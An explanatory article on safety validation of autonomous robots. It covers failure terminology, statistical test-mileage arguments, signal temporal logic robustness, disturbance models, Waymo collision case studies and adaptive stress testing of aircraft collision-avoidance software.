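# Finding and Characterising the Failure Modes of Autonomous Robots

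## Robot failures and why rare ones must be searched for

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Self-driving cars, warehouse robot arms and unmanned underwater vehicles are examples, and aircraft collision-avoidance software raises the same problems. These systems mostly work, but they fail in situations that are uncommon, often odd, and hard to guess in advance, so engineers have to search for them. This search is called safety validation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) defines it as investigating whether a system keeps to a safety property in the setting where it will operate. A safety property is a statement that some bad event, such as a collision, will not happen.

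### Fault, error, failure and failure mode

Engineers who study dependable systems distinguish between faults, errors and failures, mostly following the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's internal or external state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. Failure modes are the different forms a failure can take. For testing, it helps to think of a failure mode as a group of failures that share a pattern or a cause.

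A pair of minor collisions shows all four. A driverless car belonging to Waymo, the US robotaxi company, hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had riders aboard, and Waymo (2024) reported no injuries and minor damage. The pickup stayed at an angle to the tow truck instead of following in line behind it. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013*, filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo's software could wrongly predict where a vehicle in that position would go next.

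The fault was in the software that predicts how other vehicles will move. It was dormant, causing no error, on every trip without such a tow. The recall covers production dates from March 2022 to December 2023, so the fault may have gone unnoticed for well over a year. It became active when a car came up behind the pickup, and the resulting error was a wrong predicted path in the car's internal state. Errors often don't lead to failures. If the car had been about to turn off the road, the wrong prediction would have had no visible effect. Here the car acted on the prediction, and the failure was its contact with the pickup. The second car's contact was another failure of the same mode.

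The words "adjudged or hypothesized" reflect that identifying a fault is partly a matter of judgement. One could blame whoever hitched up the pickup. Avižienis and colleagues would allow the unusual tow to count as an external fault, but an external fault does harm only if the system already has an internal fault that makes it vulnerable. They also recognise that a system can meet its specification and still fail, because the specification described the job badly.

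### The parts of a test

If a tester wants to reproduce the tow-truck collision in a simulator, the system under test is the driving software. More generally, it is the robot or control software in which the tester is looking for failures. Its policy is the rule, often a trained neural network, that turns what the robot senses into actions. A scenario is one specified situation, including its starting conditions and the behaviour of everything around the robot. An example could be a two-lane road with a tow truck ahead, travelling at 25 miles per hour and towing a pickup at an angle. A rollout is one run of the system through a scenario. A disturbance is anything in the rollout that the tester can vary and the robot does not control, such as the angle of the pickup's rear axle, a change in the tow truck's speed, or sensor noise.

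Corso and colleagues write this as *s* = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the sequence of disturbances over the whole rollout, *s* is the resulting sequence of states, and *f* is the simulator with the system running inside it. The system and its environment stay fixed, so the tester can change the outcome only by changing *x*. The tester usually also needs a disturbance model, *p*(*x*), which gives the probability of each sequence in real use. Experts can supply these probabilities, or the tester can learn them from recorded data.

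The search is much harder because *x* is a sequence. A tester who can pick one of ten disturbances at each of twenty time steps has 10²⁰ sequences to choose from. Running them all at a million rollouts a second would take about three million years.

### Black-box testing and white-box proof

When it is impossible to run every sequence, one alternative is to prove something about all of them. White-box methods do this using knowledge of the system's internals. In formal verification, an engineer builds a mathematical model of the system, then uses a theorem prover or a model checker (a program that examines the states the model can reach) to check whether any permitted disturbance leads to a violation. When the method works, it either finds a failure or proves that there is none.

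Researchers have proved properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but Corso and colleagues judged networks with millions or billions of parameters generally too large for such techniques. Three years later, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues still called scaling to large networks a challenge in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023).

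In black-box testing, the tester feeds in inputs and observes outputs without assuming anything about how the system works internally. Moss and colleagues used it to test a neural network that detects the runway in camera images from a landing aircraft. They varied the approach angle and the distance to the runway, generated the corresponding images in a simulator, and recorded whether the network detected the runway. The same procedure would work on a detector of any design. Grey-box methods use partial knowledge of the system's internals.

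A tester can disprove a safety property with a single failing rollout, but can never prove it with rollouts that don't fail. Those only make failure look less likely, by an amount the tester can calculate fairly exactly.

### The rule of three

Suppose a robot fails in a fraction *p* of the scenarios it meets, and suppose the tester draws scenarios independently, with the same frequencies as in real use. The chance that one run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than *p*, the tester needs a streak so long that a robot with that rate would produce it by luck no more than 5% of the time:

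(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.00, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, after *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 scenarios, the rule requires 300,000 clean runs (the exact figure is 299,572). Ten thousand clean runs would show only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, a bound thirty times too high. At one minute per trial on a physical robot arm, 300,000 trials take 208 days of continuous operation. A single failure raises the requirement to roughly 474,000 runs.

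Waiting for failures to occur has two further drawbacks. If the engineers change the software partway through, the earlier runs tested a different system, and the engineers need to show separately that the change did not matter before they can count those runs. A tester who waits long enough to see a failure also learns very little from the other runs. At this rate, 99,999 in every 100,000 runs end without incident, and the one failure may not resemble the next.

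### The mileage argument

The best-known use of this arithmetic is Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, which estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance the cars would have to drive without a death to demonstrate a rate no higher than that. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover it. By 2015, Google's test fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

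That figure is a lower bound because it assumes nothing goes wrong. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for cars that sometimes fail, and did the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are far more common than deaths.

| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the rate is no higher than the human rate, given no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
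| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| That the rate is 20% better than the human rate (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The estimate would be precise enough only after about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety through test driving alone and would need other methods, such as simulation.

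Ten years later, one company, Waymo, has driven roughly that distance. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026 and says its fleet covers more than 4 million miles a week, so it probably passed 275 million in early July. The human benchmark has hardly changed. Truck News' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025* (2026) gives the official estimate as 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles.

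This mileage is weaker evidence about deaths than it seems. The 275 million mile figure applies only if there are no deaths, and the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) lists three fatal crashes involving a Waymo, in San Francisco, Arizona and Dallas. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but the human rate counts deaths regardless of blame. If all three count, the required mileage rises to about 710 million by the same statistical method.

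The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are common enough to compare and the difference is large. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 95%. The company made that comparison itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the regulator. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta* (2026) cites a supporting outside study, published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in July 2026, which found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers. Experts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times cautioned that the data reflect limited operating conditions. For instance, Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, and its main cities get little or no snow.

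The 2016 estimate is out of date in one respect, because a large fleet can now measure its injury rate by driving. Failures must still be searched for, since that measurement comes only after the cars are already carrying passengers. Waymo describes its road data as retrospective, and decides before a software release whether it is safe enough, using a safety case (a structured argument backed by test evidence). Fleet averages are also poorly suited to finding individual faults. Two low-speed contacts with a towed pickup barely affect a crash rate, yet they exposed a fault that every car in the fleet shared. A prototype underwater vehicle that exists in two or three copies will never have a large enough fleet to produce a useful average.

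### Three tasks of safety validation

Corso and colleagues distinguish three search tasks. They write ψ for the specification, which states precisely what the system must do.

- **Falsification** looks for any disturbance sequence *x* whose rollout violates ψ.
- **Most-likely failure analysis** looks for the violating sequence with the highest probability *p*(*x*).
- **Failure probability estimation** computes how often a rollout violates ψ when disturbances occur as often as the disturbance model *p* implies.

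Falsification is the easiest method to start using because it needs no disturbance model, and it is good at finding problems nobody had thought of. But it can also return unhelpful failures: if the search places no limits on how pedestrians move, it will soon find that a car hits someone who sprints into its path from behind a van, which no car could avoid. Searching for the most likely failure instead favours plausible events, which gives engineers a better idea of what to fix first.

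Neither task yields a failure rate. Suppose the most likely failing sequence has a probability of one in a million, and ten thousand other failing sequences have a probability of one in ten million each. Together, those others make the robot fail once in a thousand rollouts, a rate that can't be inferred from the most likely failure alone. Regulators deciding whether to certify a system need the total failure probability. Moss and colleagues point out that estimating it well also accomplishes the other two tasks, because the estimate requires knowing where the failures lie and how likely each one is. This estimation is the most demanding of the three tasks, and its result can be no better than the disturbance model it uses.

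In practice these tasks are part of a longer loop. Engineers first write the specification, usually in a form that also gives each rollout a robustness value, which measures how close it came to violating the specification. Testers search for failures in simulation, then estimate how often they occur, often by importance sampling, which draws extra samples from the dangerous region and corrects for the resulting bias. They repeat the worst cases on the real machine, because a simulator can produce failures that the hardware does not have and miss ones that it does. They sort the confirmed failures into modes, with or without a published taxonomy, and trace each mode to a fault. Engineers repair the fault, and testers check that the old failures are gone and that the repair has not introduced new ones. Waymo went through the later steps after the tow-truck collisions, tracing the cause, building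 and testing a fix, and beginning to send it to the fleet on 20 December 2023. It started this work only after a collision on a public road, and searching is meant to let engineers start earlier.

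## Specifying what counts as failure and what may vary

Before a computer can search for failures, the tester has to define failure in terms the computer can check. Slides on formal requirements from Toyota Research Institute of North America suggest that "never crash, unless" is a more useful requirement than "never crash" alone. The engineer then has to specify the exceptions. The tester also has to decide what the search may change, and how likely each change is in real use.

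### From a requirement to a number

Engineers often write specifications for robots in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for stating how measured quantities such as distance or speed must behave over time. An STL formula combines simple inequalities, such as "the distance is greater than 2 m", using *and*, *or* and *not* and the time operators *always*, *eventually* and *until*, each of which can have a time limit. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation in which two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and within 100 feet vertically at the same moment.

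A formula like this gives a verdict on a rollout, and it also gives a robustness value. Suppose the rule for a warehouse robot is "always keep more than 2 m away from people", and the robot passes a worker at recorded distances of 9, 5, 2.6 and 3.1 m. Subtracting 2 m from each gives the margin at that moment. *Always* takes the smallest margin, because one bad moment is enough to break the rule:

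ρ = min(9 − 2, 5 − 2, 2.6 − 2, 3.1 − 2) = 0.6 m.

The robot passed with 60 cm to spare. If the worker had stepped towards it and the third distance had been 1.7 m, the value would have been −0.3 m, a failure. *Eventually* takes the largest margin, since the condition only has to hold at one moment. *And* takes the smaller of two values, *or* takes the larger, and *not* flips the sign, so even a long formula gives a single number.

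The robustness value gives a search a quantity to minimise. Pass or fail results alone can't show which of two passing runs came closer to failure, but a run with a robustness of 0.6 m came closer than one with 3 m. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) defines falsification as finding the starting conditions and inputs that minimise robustness, and counts any value below zero as a counterexample. Testers often simplify the search by choosing an input's value at a few evenly spaced times and joining the points with straight lines, so five numbers might be enough to describe ten seconds of a pedestrian's walking speed.

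*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses the same formula to guide the search and to judge the result. A large language model drafts the formula, and a program checks that it is well formed. The formulas give times in seconds and don't refer to lanes on a particular map, so one specification works on any road scene.

Robustness values have weaknesses. The 0.6 m above depends on four readings, and the robot may have come closer between them. The choice of units can also distort the search. A robot arm might have to keep either its speed below 0.25 m/s or its distance from people above 500 mm. At 0.2 m/s and 900 mm, the margins are 0.05 and 400. *Or* takes the larger, so speeding the arm up doesn't lower the robustness value until the person is almost at the 500 mm line. In metres the second margin would be 0.4 for the same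 behaviour. Testers can rescale each quantity by its normal range, though this range may not be known in advance, as Corso and colleagues note. They also describe keeping a separate value for each quantity and letting the algorithm choose which one to lower next.

### Choosing what to measure

Distance is only one possible measure of danger. Time-to-collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing, so it estimates how long they have left if neither changes speed. *AgentDrive* (2026), a set of simulated driving scenarios, treats 0.5 seconds as the threshold for unsafe and 1 second as the threshold for a near miss. Task success asks whether the robot did its job. These measures can disagree completely about which rollout was worst, as in three invented examples:

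| What the car does | Margin over a 2 m gap | Shortest time-to-collision | Reaches its destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 3 m behind a lorry at the same motorway speed | 1 m | Infinite | Yes |
| Approaches a turning car at 10 m/s; the other car clears the road when 8 m away | 6 m | 0.8 s | Yes |
| Stays parked, 30 m from any traffic | 28 m | Infinite | No |

A search for low time-to-collision would never pick out the car behind the lorry, even though that car would have almost no time to react if the lorry braked. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of such measures, found that time-to-collision computed with a simple motion prediction is also infinite in many intersection scenes, and advised against relying on it alone there. Readers also need to check how each paper defines the term, because in *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving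 Systems* (2024), "time to collision" means how long a scenario runs before the first crash.

For a robot arm, task success might mean that a cup is in the rack within 60 seconds. Without a deadline, no recording of finite length can show that the arm would never have succeeded. A yes-or-no result can't guide the search for failures, because an arm that missed the rack by a centimetre scores the same as one that never moved. Measuring the cup's distance from the rack distinguishes the two. The tester also needs a safety rule, because this distance doesn't show whether the arm knocked a glass off the table on its way to a successful placement.

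In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) ran into several of these problems when they turned 19 driving rules into scores. One rule required the car to stay within the drivable area, and the natural score was how much of the car lay outside it. Once the whole car was outside, that score stopped rising however much farther the car went, so they added a term for distance. For keeping clear of other vehicles, they could score either the worst moment or the sum of all the violations. The worst-moment score favours a car that is slightly too close for a whole minute over one that is much too close for an instant, whereas the sum can favour the second car.

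The researchers checked the rules against 92 scenarios in which people had chosen between two trajectories. The original wording matched people's preferences about 81% of the time. When the rule was changed to check only whether the car's centre, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, the trajectory ranked higher by the rules changed in 69 comparisons and agreement fell to 79%. The original score is better than it looks, because the typical annotator agreed with the group only about 84% of the time.

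When there are many rules, the tester also has to rank them. In one example from *ScenicRules*, a Waymo car rightly broke the lane rule by swerving towards the oncoming lane to avoid a fallen scooter rider. Chang and colleagues give each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. With four rules, the weights might be 8, 4, 1 and 1, so a collision (8) outweighs breaking all the others together (6). Across their tests of two simple driving programs, between 77% and 99% of runs broke at least one rule, so the results would have meant little without weights.

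### Listing the conditions to vary

The outer limit on what to vary is the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions the manufacturer designed the system to work in. For a car, these include road type, weather, time of day and geographic area. For an underwater vehicle, they might be depth, current and water clarity. If a robotaxi's ODD excludes snow, setting off into a blizzard is a failure, but a skid in the blizzard is weak evidence about its ordinary driving.

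Within the ODD, engineers use hazard analysis to decide which conditions to test. In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), they list each component, the ways it can fail, and what each failure would do to the whole machine. An entry for an underwater vehicle might be a depth sensor that freezes at its last reading, so that the vehicle keeps diving. Traditionally, engineers score each entry from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores, so 9, 3 and 6 give 162. The product is a crude guide, because a minor fault that happens constantly can outrank a rare lethal one. But engineers can turn the depth-sensor entry directly into a disturbance by freezing the reading at some moment for some length of time.

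FMEA is weaker at finding accidents in which every part works as designed. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, starts instead from the losses that engineers want to prevent. They draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask what would happen if the controller failed to give it, gave it in the wrong situation, gave it too early or too late, or stopped it too soon or continued it too long.

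When a robot arm hands a tool to a person, its controller may command the gripper to open at the wrong time. If the gripper opens before the person has hold of the tool, the tool falls, and if it opens late, the arm may drag the person's hand along. Engineers then ask why the controller might make each mistake. For example, its force sensor may be unable to distinguish a tug from an accidental bump, in which case the tester should add bumps to the simulation.

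ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles published in 2022, deals with hazards that arise without any malfunction, because the specification was incomplete, the system was not capable enough, or people misused it in a foreseeable way. In the standard, a triggering condition is a feature of a scenario that sets off the hazardous behaviour, such as the angled pickup behind the tow truck. The standard sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The pickup scenario was unknown and hazardous until the first Waymo car hit the pickup. The collision made the scenario known, and a working repair would make it safe. Nobody can list the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain, so engineers have to estimate their number indirectly, for example from how often new ones still turn up in testing.

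Even a short list of conditions produces many scenarios. Chang and colleagues' generator combines types of road user, manoeuvres and positions, and can produce over a million scenarios with three other road users. For two cars and a pedestrian, there were 3,232 combinations. The researchers picked 100 so that every combination left out differed from at least one of them in no more than two of seven attributes. They also turned California collision reports into 27 near-accident scenarios. In each scenario, they left details such as speed and braking force as ranges for the search to explore.

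### Fitting a disturbance model

A disturbance model describes how often different disturbances within the possible range occur. To fit one, a tester collects recordings from the conditions in the ODD and picks a probability distribution with a few adjustable parameters. The tester then sets the parameters to the values that make the recordings most probable, and checks the result against recordings not used for fitting. The model can also depend on the current state of the scene, as it should for a pedestrian who hurries when a car approaches.

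Suppose a tester places a robot in front of a plain wall, takes thousands of distance readings, and finds that the errors fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Under that curve, an error of 30 cm or more occurs about once in 500 million readings. If glass doors in the real building cause such an error once in 10,000 readings, the model underestimates the rate of these errors by a factor of 50,000. A search for likely failures based on this model would miss those caused by the glass doors, and an estimated failure rate would be far too low.

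Treating each moment as independent causes even larger errors. If a camera system misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing the pedestrian in ten given consecutive frames is 10⁻²⁰. But whatever hid the pedestrian in one frame, such as glare, is usually still there in the next. If a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next 90% likely, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 1 in 260.

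A model can also make strange behaviour too likely, so that the search produces many scenarios in which pedestrians leap at cars. Corso and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to penalise the search when simulated road users break traffic laws or other constraints. This makes the results more plausible, but real drivers do run red lights, and a disturbance with a probability of zero will never appear in the samples. Generative simulators, which learn whole scenes from recordings, need fewer handwritten assumptions but can still miss events that the recordings lack.

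The average can also hide the places that matter. A child running out between stopped cars is very rare across a whole city but much less rare outside a school at 8:30 in the morning, so a model that ignores place and time will rank it wrongly.

### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody aboard hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, described the collision in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), based on video from the car and a school camera. According to the report, five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly through the gap between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph,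 braked but hit her. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. The NTSB report gives no impact speed or probable cause.

Waymo itself reported the impact speed. Its *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also says that, according to Waymo's own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 14 mph would involve more than five times as much energy as one at 6 mph.

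The accounts also differ on what hid the child. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which opened the regulator's investigation, describes a double-parked SUV. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) attributes that detail to Waymo. A tester rebuilding the scene should prefer the queue that the NTSB describes, because that account rests on video.

Whether this was a failure of the system depends first on the specification. The car violated "never touch a pedestrian", which makes contact at any speed a failure, but it satisfied "stay below the posted limit" with a robustness value of 8 mph. Scored by collision energy, the contact would be a failure, but a less severe one than the human driver in Waymo's model would have caused.

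The tester must then decide when to start judging the car. Waymo's comparison begins when the girl comes into view, so it mostly measures reaction speed. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman objected that a careful driver would already have slowed down, because children appearing between cars are normal at school drop-off. NHTSA is similarly asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" given the school, the time and the children nearby. It also asked Waymo for the ODD in each area where its cars operate, and how often each car had driven through a school zone.

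Waymo's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the approach speed mattered. Constant braking over a fixed distance takes a fixed amount off the square of the speed. Braking from 17 to 6 mph takes off 17² − 6² = 253, so the same braking over the same distance would stop a car travelling at up to √253, or about 15.9 mph. A car arriving at 15 mph, the speed limit 40 feet earlier, would therefore have stopped before reaching the girl. This estimate relies on an impact speed that the investigators have not published, and a slower car would have arrived later, when the girl was somewhere else. But it supports Koopman's point that an "unavoidable" collision may have been avoidable a few seconds earlier. Waymo (2022) also supports this point, reporting that the company's simulated car prevented more than half of potentially avoidable fatal collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example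 by slowing down early.

The choice of human driver for the comparison also matters. In June 2026, Waymo introduced a new model of a careful and competent driver that can anticipate risks as well as react to them (Waymo, 2026). This is closer to the comparison Koopman wants, but the announcement gives no new figure for Santa Monica. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025), the research behind the model, tested it on three kinds of conflict between vehicles but none with a pedestrian.

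Some testers remove unavoidable collisions from their results. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* excludes cases in which an obstacle suddenly appears inside the car's safety zone, on the grounds that no driving system could avoid them. This keeps a search from collecting such cases, and some search methods also reward avoidable failures directly. But a tester who applied the exclusion to the Santa Monica collision might discard it without asking why the car was doing 17 mph beside a school queue. It would be fairer to rerun the scene from several seconds earlier, with different approach speeds, and check whether any reasonable way of driving prevents the collision.

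Blame is a separate matter, though people take it into account. In one of Chang and colleagues' scenarios, pedestrians walked up close to the car, and most annotators wanted it to hold its course instead of swerving, because the pedestrians had caused the problem. Santa Monica police said the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. That may matter legally, but it doesn't settle whether the car should have expected her.

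The investigators have not settled it either. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) described both investigations as open in June, and The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* mentioned NHTSA's in November without reporting an outcome. Meanwhile, a tester can write the expected caution into the specification, for example "always stay below 15 mph when passing stopped cars near a school at drop-off time". The Santa Monica car would score −2 mph on that rule. It would have scored the same if no child had run out, so testers could find the problem in ordinary rollouts without a collision.

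## Searching for the most likely failure

Once every rollout has a robustness value, falsification becomes an optimisation problem. When failures are rare, randomly drawn disturbance sequences almost never produce one, so testers use an optimiser, a program that uses the results so far to pick the next sequence.

### Choosing an optimiser

The choice depends mainly on how long a rollout takes, how many variables there are, and how much of the simulator the tester can see or control. As a rough guide:

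| Method | Cost of a rollout | Variables | What the simulator must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian optimisation | High (minutes or hours) | Few | The final robustness value |
| Evolutionary search | Low | Many | The final robustness value |
| Tree search | Low | Many, chosen step by step | A way to return to an earlier moment |
| Reinforcement learning | Low, because training needs many rollouts | Many, over long rollouts | Reset and step functions, and usually its state |
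| Gradients | Low or high | Very many | Derivatives of the simulator and the robot's software |

At an hour per rollout, one computer can run only 168 in a week. Bayesian optimisation makes good use of these few rollouts by fitting a statistical model to their results. The model predicts the robustness value of any untried sequence and gives the uncertainty of that prediction. Suppose it predicts 0.8 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m for one sequence, and 1.0 m with a standard deviation of 0.6 m for another. The values two standard deviations below these predictions are 0.6 m and −0.2 m, so the algorithm runs the second sequence, which has the lower value. The usual model, a Gaussian process, works poorly with many variables or many results.

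Evolutionary search keeps a population of disturbance sequences, combines the ones that made the robot perform worst, and adds random changes. It isn't guaranteed to find the best answer, but Corso and colleagues note in their survey that it has worked on very large input spaces, including in tests of software that keeps several aircraft apart. Evolutionary search and the previous method both treat the whole sequence as one object, so they struggle with long rollouts.

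Tree search builds the sequence of disturbances one step at a time, so it can reuse the first steps of a promising rollout, although long rollouts can make the tree enormous. Reinforcement learning trains a policy that chooses each disturbance based on the current situation. It works with long rollouts and with randomness that the tester can't control, but the training can be slow and unstable.

Gradients show how to change every variable at once, but a tester can't compute them directly for a black-box system. A second problem is that the robustness value depends only on the single worst moment. In the warehouse example, a small change to any distance other than the closest one, 2.6 m, doesn't affect the result, so the gradient carries no information about those moments. Researchers address this by replacing the minimum with a smooth approximation.

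If nobody knows where the failures are, spreading tests evenly is a reasonable fallback. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends this when the hardest tasks have exposed no failures.

### Adaptive stress testing

An optimiser that only minimises robustness may return a very improbable failure. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failing rollout instead. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, write the problem as:

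maximise *p*(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × *p*(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ), provided that the rollout ends in a failure.

Here *x*ₜ is the disturbance at step *t*, and *p*(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) is its probability density given the state of the simulation at that step. Multiplying the terms assumes that disturbances at different steps are independent given the state. A tester who wants glare to last several frames therefore has to make glare part of the state.

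Adaptive stress testing then turns this search into a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. At each step, an agent observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the state changes. Here the agent is an adversary whose actions are the disturbances, and the robot is part of the world the adversary acts on.

The adversary needs only three functions from the simulator:

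- **Initialise** returns the simulation to its starting state.
- **Step** applies one disturbance and lets the robot respond. It returns the probability density of the disturbance, whether a failure has occurred, and the miss distance, which measures how close the rollout came to failure.
- **IsTerminal** checks whether the rollout has ended, either in a failure or by running out of time.

Lee and colleagues tested aircraft software supplied as a compiled program that hid its state, so their adversary chose random seeds instead of disturbances. A seed is a number from which a simulator generates its random values. The same seeds produce the same rollout, provided that all the simulator's randomness comes from them. The list of seeds used so far can therefore stand in for the hidden state, and engineers can replay a failure exactly from the complete list.

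The reward has three terms:

- At each ordinary step, the adversary receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability density. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying densities, so a higher total means a likelier rollout.
- If the rollout ends in a failure, the adversary receives a constant of zero or more. A slight failure earns as much as a severe one.
- If the rollout ends without a failure, the adversary loses the miss distance. This lets the algorithm distinguish near misses from wide ones before it has found any failure.

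The penalty for ending without a failure has to be large enough that a failure scores higher than an undisturbed rollout. Suppose the most likely failure scores 30 points less than the undisturbed rollout in log-likelihood, while the undisturbed rollout misses by 20 m and loses 20 points. With no bonus for failure, the undisturbed rollout still scores 10 points higher. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, prevent this by adding a large fixed penalty to any rollout that ends without a failure. They also point out that the likelihood of the most likely failure is an upper limit for every other individual failure. The failure a search returns gives this limit only if the search has found the global maximum, and they warn that it can settle on a local one.

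### A worked example

Suppose a rollout lasts ten steps, with one sensor error at each step. The errors are independent and follow a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (σ) of 1. The probability density of the whole sequence is then proportional to

exp(−(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*₁₀²) / 2).

Two sequences of errors both make the robot fail. One has a single 4σ error and nine zeros, so its squares add up to 16 and its density is proportional to e⁻⁸. The other has three 2σ errors and seven zeros, so its squares add up to 12 and its density is proportional to e⁻⁶. The second sequence has e², or about 7.4, times the density of the first, and its reward is 2 points higher, so the search ranks it higher. Because the errors are squared, one large error lowers the density more than a few moderate ones. Four 2σ errors would be exactly as likely as the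 single 4σ error, and five would be less likely.

The comparison is fair only between sequences of equal length. Each extra step with zero error multiplies the density by about 0.4, so a longer rollout scores worse even if nothing unusual happens in it. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor would be about 4, and longer rollouts would score better. Dividing each step's density by its highest possible value removes this effect.

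### Searching with a tree

Lee and colleagues solved the problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the seeds it has tried. Each iteration starts at the root and moves down the tree, choosing at each point the seed with the highest value of

*Q* + *c*√(ln *N* / *n*).

*Q* is the average reward collected from that point on after the algorithm chooses the seed, *N* is the number of visits to the point, and *n* is the number of times it has tried the seed there. The second term favours seeds that the algorithm has rarely tried, and *c* sets how strongly it does so. When the algorithm reaches a new point, it adds the point to the tree, finishes the rollout with random seeds, and updates the averages along the path.

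There are so many possible seeds that an algorithm could try a new one every time and never learn which were good. Lee and colleagues therefore allowed a new seed at a point only when the number already tried there was below 0.5 × *N*^0.85, where *N* is the number of visits to that point. After 100 visits, that allows about 25 seeds. The algorithm also stores the best complete rollout it has found, because the tree doesn't record the random finish that may have produced it.

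### Aircraft collision avoidance

The method was first used on aircraft, when Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing ACAS X to replace TCAS, the existing collision-avoidance system. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed when another aircraft is too close. Lee and colleagues counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning a breach of the 500-foot and 100-foot separation limits described earlier.

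All the simulated aircraft carried the same system and had perfect sensors. Pilots obeyed every instruction, the first after five seconds and later ones after three. The adversary controlled the rest of their flying, and the probability of each choice came from a model fitted to radar data on US air traffic.

With two aircraft, the search found near collisions from 18 of 100 starting positions, using 2,000 iterations for each. With three aircraft and 1,000 iterations for each position, it found them from 25 of 100. These figures are not failure rates, because the researchers chose starting positions likely to lead to trouble and the adversary then made near collisions more likely. The search could also have missed failures from the other starting positions. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found no near collisions.

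The most useful failure involved three aircraft. Their systems coordinate in pairs, and each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two. All three then received the same vertical instruction and converged without gaining any vertical separation. The developers already knew about the problem and were working on it.

Many of the two-aircraft failures were less informative. In some, a pilot flew against an instruction before obeying it, and in others a level aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards the one it was passing. Lee and colleagues considered the sudden manoeuvres even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the effect of earlier alerts to pilots about nearby traffic. This error was in the disturbance model, so a better optimiser would not have corrected it.

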